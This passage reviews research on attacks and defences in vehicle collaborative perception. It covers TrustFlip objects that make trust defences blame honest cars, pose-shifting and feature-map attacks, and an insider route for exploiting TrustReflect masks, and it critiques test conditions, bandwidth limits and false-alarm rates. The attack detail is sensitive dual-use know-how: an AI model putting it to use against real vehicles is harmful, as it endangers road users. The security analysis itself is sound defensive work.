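Liu and colleagues tested TrustFlip in 430 simulated scenarios from OPV2V, each ten frames long. The perception models were PIXOR and PointPillars with late fusion, and AttFusion and Where2comm with intermediate fusion. The table shows how often each defence treated the victim as suspicious, using the most effective object for each combination. The last column adds TrustReflect, their proposed countermeasure.

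| Defence and model | Object | No attack | TrustFlip | With TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, PIXOR | Car-shaped | 19.7% | 42.9% | 22.4% |
| MATE, PointPillars | Car-shaped | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| CAD, PIXOR | Hollow | Not reported | 47.7% | 0.5% |
| CAD, PointPillars | Hollow | Not reported | 50.8% | 0.5% |
| MADE, AttFusion | Car-shaped | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| MADE, Where2comm | Car-shaped | 9.9% | 46.0% | 11.0% |
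| LUCIA, AttFusion | Hollow | 31.7% | 39.1% | 8.3% |
| LUCIA, Where2comm | Hollow | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |

The abstract's figure of up to 87.76% of scenarios is the result for MATE with PointPillars. No whole number of scenarios out of 430 gives that percentage, so the figure cannot cover all of them. MATE's attack rates on OPV2V all fit a total of 294 sequences, so the figure probably leaves out about a third of the scenarios.

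The criteria for a successful attack also differ between defences. An attack on CAD succeeds if CAD reports a conflict at the object's location, even if it does not identify the victim as the culprit. LUCIA suppressed the victim in about a third of frames even without an attack, so attacks do not cause most of its wrongful suspicion.

The team added simulated laser returns from the objects to V2X-Real's recordings from real roads. Wrongful suspicion rose from 28% to 55% for MATE, from 9% to 44% for MADE with AttFusion, and from about 30% to 40% for LUCIA. Noisy tracking may explain MATE's smaller increase, because it caused more false suspicion when there was no attack and interrupted the evidence against the victim when there was.

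In the test that produced the 87.76% figure, average precision (AP) fell by 4.2 points. The largest loss, 6.0 points, occurred in a test with LUCIA and AttFusion, where the car-shaped object lowered AP from 80.8 to 74.8. The share of frames in which LUCIA suppressed the victim rose only from 31.7% to 32.9% in that test. Smaller reductions in the victim's weight may explain part of the loss, and the object may also have been harder to detect.

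To measure the effect of losing the victim's data, the team excluded that data from every frame without placing an object on the road. AP fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. An attacker can do more damage by waiting for a scene in which the victim has a unique view. In selected sets of 50 scenarios, wrongful suspicion reached 91% and AP fell by as much as 13 points.

### Physical prototypes

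The team built full-size versions of the hollow object and the rear-mounted panel by hand and scanned them with a LiDAR scanner on a closed road. PointPillars missed both when they were scanned from behind, but detected both from the side. The shapes were the unoptimised starting designs, so the basic principle appears to work even with imperfect construction.

The car-shaped object, which produced the highest rate of wrongful suspicion, exists only as a 3D-printed miniature at 1:35 scale. The miniatures show that the optimised shapes can be manufactured, but not that a full-size version would fool a detector. All vehicles and full-size prototypes were stationary during the scans, and the team did not report whether a defence would have distrusted the victim. In simulation, random errors of up to 10° in the object's heading reduced MATE's rate of wrongful suspicion from 88% to 86% for the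 car-shaped object and from 67% to 47% for the hollow one.

### Does sensitivity always lead to false blame?

Liu and colleagues describe a "sensitivity-attribution dilemma", in which a defence that reacts strongly to a disagreement about one object can catch subtle false data but is easier to turn against an honest vehicle. ROBOSAC is less sensitive to such disagreements. If the ego vehicle detects ten objects and one disappears from the fused result, the similarity is still 9/10, above every threshold the team tried. TrustFlip rarely made ROBOSAC exclude the victim, but ROBOSAC also misses most attacks on single objects.

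At the opposite extreme, Liu and colleagues designed SABER so that the score for a single object can limit a vehicle's overall trust. An honest vehicle that repeatedly misses a TrustFlip object would therefore lose trust just as an attacker does.

A defence that has only the vehicles' reports cannot avoid the trade-off for missing objects. An honest car that fails to detect an object can send the same list as an attacker that deliberately omits it. Any rule that flags the attacker then flags the honest car too.

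Occupancy maps add evidence that can separate the two cases. CAD builds its maps from laser points, so the two closed shapes still appear as occupied areas on the victim's map, and only the hollow object creates the conflict that CAD checks for. CAD can therefore be sensitive to ghosts without flagging a car whose detector misses a solid object.

A defence can also detect a conflict without blaming a vehicle for it. It could treat the disputed area as unknown, as CAD does outside the ego vehicle's view, and continue to use the victim's other data. This would prevent one object from discrediting an entire vehicle, though the ego vehicle would still have to drive cautiously near the disputed area. If several cars miss the same object from the same direction, the object is more likely to be the cause than dishonesty among the cars.

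### TrustReflect and the areas it excludes

TrustReflect applies this idea of limiting a dispute to one area, without retraining any model. Each vehicle runs the defence's check on its own data and marks any suspicious area as uncertain in a mask, which it sends with the data. Receivers leave the marked area out of their trust calculations.

Liu and colleagues report that this reduced TrustFlip's success by 35–100% in relative terms. The smallest reduction came from a case in which TrustFlip had little effect to begin with. MATE with PointPillars remained the most vulnerable, with wrongful suspicion at 28.6% under attack, compared with 9.5% when TrustReflect ran without an attack.

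The 99% reduction for CAD is partly a result of how the team measured success, since CAD cannot report a conflict in an area it ignores. The mask also starts only after two consecutive frames of disagreement, which leaves about a fifth of each ten-frame sequence unprotected, so the figure is hard to explain unless the count excludes those frames.

A dishonest vehicle can send masks too. Liu and colleagues argue that masking a ghost would be pointless, because receivers also exclude the attacker's data for that area from fusion. But an attacker could mask a real car that only they can see, just as they could evade SABER by declaring an area out of view. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it outside their threat model. To limit the harm, the receiver would have to treat the masked area as unknown rather than empty.

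Masks could create a more serious gap if they also protect other vehicles' data from checks. In the version for CAD, the comparison between vehicles ignores masked cells. If it ignores them for every sender, an honest car's mask would also protect an insider who lies about the same area. An attacker could then trigger the mask with a TrustFlip object and use an insider to exploit it, but the tests did not include this combination. Ignoring the masked cells only in data from the vehicle that sent the mask would avoid this problem.

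## How test conditions differ from the road

Researchers have run most attacks on simulated or recorded data, with a victim that cannot react, and studies define success differently. The table compares the main tests. "Full model" means the attacker has white-box access to the victim's perception network.

| Test | Attacker's knowledge | Data | What counts as success | Cases | Does the victim's driving react? |
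|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted feature-map attack, Zhang and colleagues | Full model, earlier frames | Simulated (OPV2V) | Spoofing: any overlap with the target. Removal: no overlap | 300 of each, ten frames long | No |
| The same attack at Mcity | Full model, earlier frames | Recorded | Share of frames, and a stop or collision in Apollo | 8, five seconds long | Apollo reacts, but the recording continues unchanged |
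| SOMBRA | Full model, data from the victim only | Simulated (OPV2V) | No overlap with the target and at most two false boxes | One target per frame | No |
| CP-FREEZER | Full model | Simulated (OPV2V) | A frame takes over 1.5 seconds | Single frames | No |
| Zero-query Pretend Benign | Five other models | Simulated and recorded | No threshold, only the fall in AP | Scenes from three datasets | No |
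| PosePert, single frames, Zhang, Zhang and Mao | Full model | Simulated and recorded | IoU above 0.5 with the false position | 300 simulated, 200 recorded | No |
| PosePert, sequences | Full perception model, with or without the prediction model | Simulated and recorded | Predicted distance below 3 m | 102 simulated, 45 recorded | No |
| PosePert, driving simulator | Full perception model | Simulated (CARLA) | Braking on a clear road, or braking late | 12 and 10 runs | Yes |
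| TrustFlip | Detection model and defence | Mostly simulated | The defence suspects an honest vehicle | 430, ten frames long | No |
| False messages, Gaber and colleagues | No model needed | Simulated traffic | Collisions compared with a run without attacks | 11 runs of one hour | Yes |

### Why the success rates are not comparable

The targeted feature-map attack succeeded in 90% of spoofing cases, but any overlap between a ghost and its target counted as success. The ghosts had an average IoU of 0.46 with their targets, so a large share of these cases would probably fail under PosePert's stricter threshold of 0.5.

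The looser rule would be useless for PosePert because nearly every case would count as a success before the attacker did anything. A car 4 m long that appears 2 m too far forward still has an IoU of 2/6, or 0.33, with its real position. PosePert's success rate also depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 75–94% at an IoU of 0.5 to 34–57% at 0.7.

IoU is also a poor measure of danger. The IoU is 0.6 whether a detector places a car 1 m too close or 1 m too far away, but only the second error leaves the nearest metre of the car outside the predicted box. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng et al., 2026) compares several accuracy measures with collision rates in simulated driving. The correlation was 0.70 for mean AP and 0.93 for a standard detection score combined with a measure that penalises boxes for leaving the near side of an object uncovered. None of the attack studies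 in the table uses such a measure.

### Simulated and recorded data

Mehr and colleagues compiled the properties of the main datasets. The last column lists some of the methods that researchers tested on each.

| Dataset | Origin | Object classes | Weather varies | LiDAR scans | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Simulated | 1 | No | 40,000 | Most attacks, CAD, LUCIA, SABER |
| V2X-Sim | Simulated | 1 | No | 47,200 | ROBOSAC, MADE, CP-uniGuard, GCP |
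| DAIR-V2X | Recorded in China | 10 | Yes | 78,000 | MADE, CP-uniGuard |
| V2V4Real | Recorded in the US | 5 | No | 20,000 | Pretend Benign, STTrust |
| V2X-Real | Recorded in the US | 10 | Yes | 33,000 | PosePert, HetPoison, TrustFlip |

PosePert's single-frame success against AttFusion was almost the same on the simulated OPV2V dataset as on the noisy real-world recordings in V2X-Real. The defences did worse on the real data. CAD's detection rate fell by more than half, because the occupancy maps that software estimates from real scans disagree with the detections even when there is no attack.

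PosePert made far fewer cases dangerous on V2X-Real than on OPV2V, which seems to contradict this. The published averages suggest that the distance between the cars explains the difference more simply than noise does. Without an attack, the predicted distance between the two cars averaged about 4.6 m on OPV2V and 7.1 m on V2X-Real. When the attacker knew the prediction model, the attack reduced this distance by 0.23 m on OPV2V and by 0.72 m on V2X-Real. The attack had more effect on V2X-Real's recorded traffic, but the distance fell below 3 m in fewer cases because the cars were further apart to begin with. The danger rate therefore depends on how closely cars drive in the chosen scenes, and neither dataset represents traffic in general.

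The selection of cases also favours the attacker. Zhang and colleagues kept only targets within 30 m of the victim, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao kept only scenarios in which the target started within 10 m. The 10 m filter removed 18 of 120 OPV2V scenarios, so suitable targets are common in that dataset, but their frequency in ordinary driving is unknown.

Recorded data also contains timing errors. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo et al., 2026) reports that participants' scans in the DAIR-V2X, V2V4Real and V2X-Seq datasets were captured 30 to 50 milliseconds apart. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.4 to 0.7 m in that time. This is about as far as PosePert shifts a car, so a test on such data cannot easily distinguish a subtle attack from a timing error.

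### Replays and single frames

A replay continues unchanged after the victim's software brakes, so the software receives a view from a position increasingly far ahead of where the real car would be. For example, if the recorded car travels at a steady 10 m/s and the software brakes at 6 m/s², after two seconds the real car would have stopped about 12 m behind the recorded position.

A replay can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be on the road. A car that has slowed for a ghost object might get a clear view of the empty road and drive on, which would make the attack weaker than it appears in the replay. But a replay also leaves out the car behind, which may not stop in time.

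The closed-loop tests of PosePert and of false messages avoid this problem, but both help the attacker in other ways. The PosePert test leaves out honest collaborators, and the false-message test switches off the safe-distance rule. Gaber and colleagues also ran only one traffic scenario.

Single-frame tests don't measure how an attack performs over time. A tracker may ignore an object until it has appeared in several frames. If a ghost appears in 90% of frames and the failures are independent, it appears in three given frames in a row 73% of the time, and in ten in a row 35% of the time. But an attacker doesn't always need an unbroken run, since an intermittent ghost stopped the car at Mcity.

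Subtle attacks lose more of their effect from one stage to the next. Zhang, Zhang and Mao calculated the path that would most mislead the victim's prediction model. If the tracker had received exactly that path, the median prediction error would have been about 9 m. The attack achieved an error of about 3 m because the detector did not place the car exactly where the attacker wanted it.

### Unknown models, more sensors and cautious planners

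Most feature-map attacks assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the perception model. This makes them look stronger than they would be if each manufacturer used its own network. SOMBRA tested whether attacks transfer between models, but its models were closely related, so the results do not show whether attacks would transfer to less similar networks. Tests also overstate an attack's strength when they give the attacker data from collaborators that would be out of range on a real road.

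An attack can succeed without full knowledge of the rest of the driving software. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao let the attacker query the prediction model without access to its gradients, 19–28% of OPV2V cases became dangerous, compared with 25–46% with full access. Using a different prediction model, Trajectron++, raised the share above the full-access level in two of three comparisons, which they attribute to the model amplifying noise in the observed positions. An unfamiliar model can therefore be an easier target. However, Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested only academic open-source components, not commercial systems or driving models that combine perception and planning in one network.

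The tests in the table also rely mainly on LiDAR, while production cars usually combine several types of sensor. A camera or radar would often detect a nearby car that an attack had erased, but it would help less against a ghost object behind a truck.

Zhang and colleagues tested a check from the LIFE defence that matches objects in the LiDAR data with objects in the victim's camera image. It caught about 80% of ray-casting attacks on early fusion, but its false alarm rate was 26%. The errors of the LiDAR and camera detectors add up, especially for distant objects.

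If a planner slows down whenever the shared data and the vehicle's own sensors disagree, a car hidden by an attack is less likely to cause a collision, but any fake object can slow the vehicle down. Tests without such a planner probably overstate the risk from attacks that hide real objects, but they may understate how easily false data can cause unnecessary braking.

### How much data a radio link can carry

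A LiDAR scanner with 128 lasers that takes 2,048 readings per laser on each turn produces about 262,000 points. At four numbers of 4 bytes each per point, a frame is roughly 4 MB. At ten frames a second, early fusion then needs

4 MB × 8 × 10 = 320 megabits a second

for each vehicle that shares. This is at the high end. The scans in V2V4Real were just under 1 MB, and *Statistical Analysis and End-to-End Performance Evaluation of Traffic Models for Automotive Data* (2025) also gives an average of 1 MB, which reduces the sum to 80 megabits.

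Even the smaller figure exceeds what the two established V2X radio technologies, IEEE 802.11p and LTE V2X, can carry. *Towards mmWave V2X in 5G and Beyond to Support Automated Driving* (2020) gives their maximum rates as 27 and 28.8 megabits a second. Measured rates are much lower. Wu and colleagues equipped three cars and a roadside unit with commercial C-V2X radios and recorded the data received in traffic. *Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) uses their results to calculate a throughput of 1.6 megabits a second, since 178.5 KB took 893 milliseconds to arrive.

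Drive tests for *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found upload speeds of 25 to 35 megabits a second on commercial 4G and 5G networks. A test car in Dresden reached 65 megabits a second on a mobile network, according to *VALISENS* (2025).

| Link | Megabits a second | Time to send one 4 MB frame |
|---|---|---|
| C-V2X, measured in traffic | 1.6 | 20 s |
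| IEEE 802.11p, maximum | 27 | 1.2 s |
| LTE V2X, maximum | 28.8 | 1.1 s |
| Commercial 4G and 5G upload, measured | 25–35 | 0.9–1.3 s |
| 5G upload in Dresden, measured | 65 | 0.5 s |

The 320 megabits are 200 times the measured C-V2X rate. Millimetre-wave radio could in principle carry a gigabit a second or more, but a fast link alone may not be enough. *A survey on road safety and traffic efficiency vehicular applications* (2024) describes a test-track trial that used pre-5G equipment to send LiDAR data from one car to another through a server. Lost packets and computing time caused such long delays that sharing was safe only at very low speeds.

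Feature maps are smaller but still too large for the C-V2X link. Wu and colleagues tested six intermediate-fusion models with three collaborators. Delivering one frame took from 0.9 seconds for CoSDH, which sends the least data, to 107 seconds for V2VNet. With a single collaborator, CoSDH still needed 0.3 seconds. Compared with an unlimited network, mean AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.61 for CoSDH and from 0.75 to 0.23 for V2VNet, whose reduced score was about what a single car achieved without sharing. The paper reports a maximum accuracy loss of 49%, but V2VNet's AP fell by 0.52, or 69%.

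These delays also affect attackers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a feature-map attack must be ready within T − 2t, where T is the time between scans and t is the transmission delay. With T = 100 milliseconds and t = 298 milliseconds, the result is negative, so the attacker would have to predict the scene several frames ahead instead of one. Packet loss could also be higher than the 10% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Wu and colleagues measured about 38% on the C-V2X link, even after reducing the data to fit its capacity.

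The same bandwidth limit applies to defences. CAD's occupancy maps need about 0.8 megabits per second per vehicle, so three collaborators would need about 2.4 megabits per second, which is more than the measured link can carry even without any feature maps.

Better protocols may close part of this gap. In Mirror-JEPA, a protocol designed by Yang and colleagues, the sender keeps an exact copy of what the receiver holds and transmits mainly what has changed. In a replay of CooperScene data with a simulated link, Mirror-JEPA reached an AP of 69 at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 54 for full messages that arrive 0.9 seconds late and 70 for instant delivery. Its average data rate was about 1.2 megabits a second, low enough for the measured link. Yang and colleagues did not test attacks. Because the receiver keeps old features until the sender replaces them, a false feature might persist even if the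 attacker sends it only once.

Object lists already fit. The Dresden testbed transmitted 33 KB a second for 81 objects updated ten times a second, or about 0.26 megabits. (A table in *VALISENS* gives 33 kilobits instead, but that would leave only 5 bytes for each object report.)

### What is in use in late 2026

Production Volkswagen models in Europe send status messages in the form of Cooperative Awareness Messages. Object lists are less widely deployed, and the European evidence for them comes from research systems such as the Dresden testbed rather than cars on sale.

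The research on the United States and China describes testbeds and recorded datasets but does not show how many production cars send status messages or object lists. In the United States, researchers have equipped cars and roadside units at Mcity and in California. In China, the DAIR-V2X dataset combines recordings from a car and roadside sensors, and the technology company Baidu is among the firms investing in V2X platforms.

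None of the studies identifies a production system that shares feature maps, and manufacturers might avoid them because of the bandwidth they need. *CooperDrive* (2026), a recent trial on real vehicles, shared finished detections instead because feature sharing would have needed over 660 megabits a second, apparently without compression. Its process, from perception to planning, took an average of 89 milliseconds. The attacks that researchers have studied most closely therefore apply to systems with no documented production use. The simplest attacks are on status messages and object lists, the formats closest to use in everyday traffic.

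None of the studies documents an attack on collaborative perception in ordinary traffic. The closest evidence is the Mcity replays, stationary TrustFlip objects on a closed road, and floods of valid messages sent to commercial radio units. The lack of field attacks is weak evidence that the technology is secure, because there are few systems to attack. An isolated attack could also be mistaken for a sensor fault unless the car had stored the messages it received.

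### What a 5% false-alarm rate means at ten frames a second

Papers on defences often report detection at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If this rate applies to each frame, a car that processes ten frames a second has

0.05 × 10 = 0.5 false alarms a second

or one every two seconds and 1,800 an hour. If it applies to each object and the defence checks three objects per frame, about 14% of frames contain a false alarm. Zhang, Zhang and Mao do not report a false-alarm rate for PoseGuard in continuous driving, where its first two stages should reduce the number of checks.

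Requiring three alarms in a row before responding would reduce false responses. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once every 14 minutes. They would be more frequent on the road, where false alarms would come in clusters because a car that is hard to detect in one frame is usually still hard to detect in the next. The rule would also delay the response until at least 0.2 seconds after the first alarm. Again assuming independence, an attack that triggers an alarm in 80% of frames would do so in three given consecutive frames only 51% of the time.

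To limit false alarms to one an hour at 10 frames a second, a defence can raise no more than one in every 36,000 frames. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 108,000 independent frames without a false alarm. OPV2V has 11,464 frames, and SimBEV2X, the largest dataset that Mehr and colleagues list, has 102,200. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so the number of independent frames is much smaller. Current benchmarks are therefore too small to confirm that a defence's false alarm rate is low enough for the road, although they can reveal a rate that is too high.

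The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers and where it occurs. Ignoring shared data for a tenth of a second does little harm, but braking or reporting an honest car to the authorities does a lot. More than 80% of CAD's false alarms were over 60 m from any honest vehicle, and most concerned real objects that the detector had placed inaccurately. Such alarms would rarely justify an emergency stop.

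### Failures without an attacker

Collaborative perception also fails when every participant is honest. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in closed-loop simulation in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception: How Far Are We?* They kept only routes that the driving software completed without violations when it had perfect perception, so that any failure would come from perception. A roadside unit was always available to share data. The table shows the percentage of routes with a collision. "Delay" means shared data arrived 0.5 to 1 second late, and "pose error" means the collaborator's reported position was off by up to 0.6 m along each horizontal axis and its heading by up to 0.6°.

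| System | Normal | Delay | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 36.8% | – | – |
| Early fusion | 26.3% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| Late fusion | 26.3% | 36.8% | 31.6% |
| F-Cooper | 31.6% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| V2X-ViT | 26.3% | 42.1% | 26.3% |

Sharing reduced collisions under normal conditions, but either fault raised the four systems' average collision rate from 27.6% to 35.5%, almost the rate of a car that shares nothing. The percentages fit a total of 19 routes, so the gap between 26.3% and 36.8% is only two routes, and the ranking of the systems means little. The delays are realistic because the tested range includes the 0.9 seconds that CoSDH's messages took over C-V2X.

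Benchmark accuracy did not predict driving accuracy well. With LiDAR, the four designs scored an AP of 0.87–0.96 at an IoU of 0.5 on OPV2V, but only 0.44–0.61 in the driving simulator, even without communication faults. Driving is not the only cause of the drop, because the test environments also differ, but the gap suggests that attack and defence results on OPV2V start from an unusually high baseline accuracy.

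Guo and colleagues also examined which errors preceded violations (collisions, leaving the road or failing to finish the route). With pose errors, the strongest predictor was an object that the ego vehicle located correctly on its own but misplaced after using shared data. Each additional such error raised the odds of a violation by 16.9%. They tested six types of error under three conditions on a small set of routes, so about one of the 18 results could be significant by chance. Still, the finding supports the concern behind PosePert that moving a visible car slightly can matter as much as hiding it.

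Honest participants can make errors that look exactly like attacks. On OPV2V, late fusion added an average of 1.1 false boxes per frame that the ego vehicle had not reported by itself, even when every participant was honest. A defence that flagged every such box would raise an alarm in most frames.

Late data can cause a missed object and a ghost object at once, and both are also signs of an attack. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a car moved 5.6 m in the 0.8 seconds before the receiver fused the data. The receiver missed the car at its real position and detected a ghost where the car had been.
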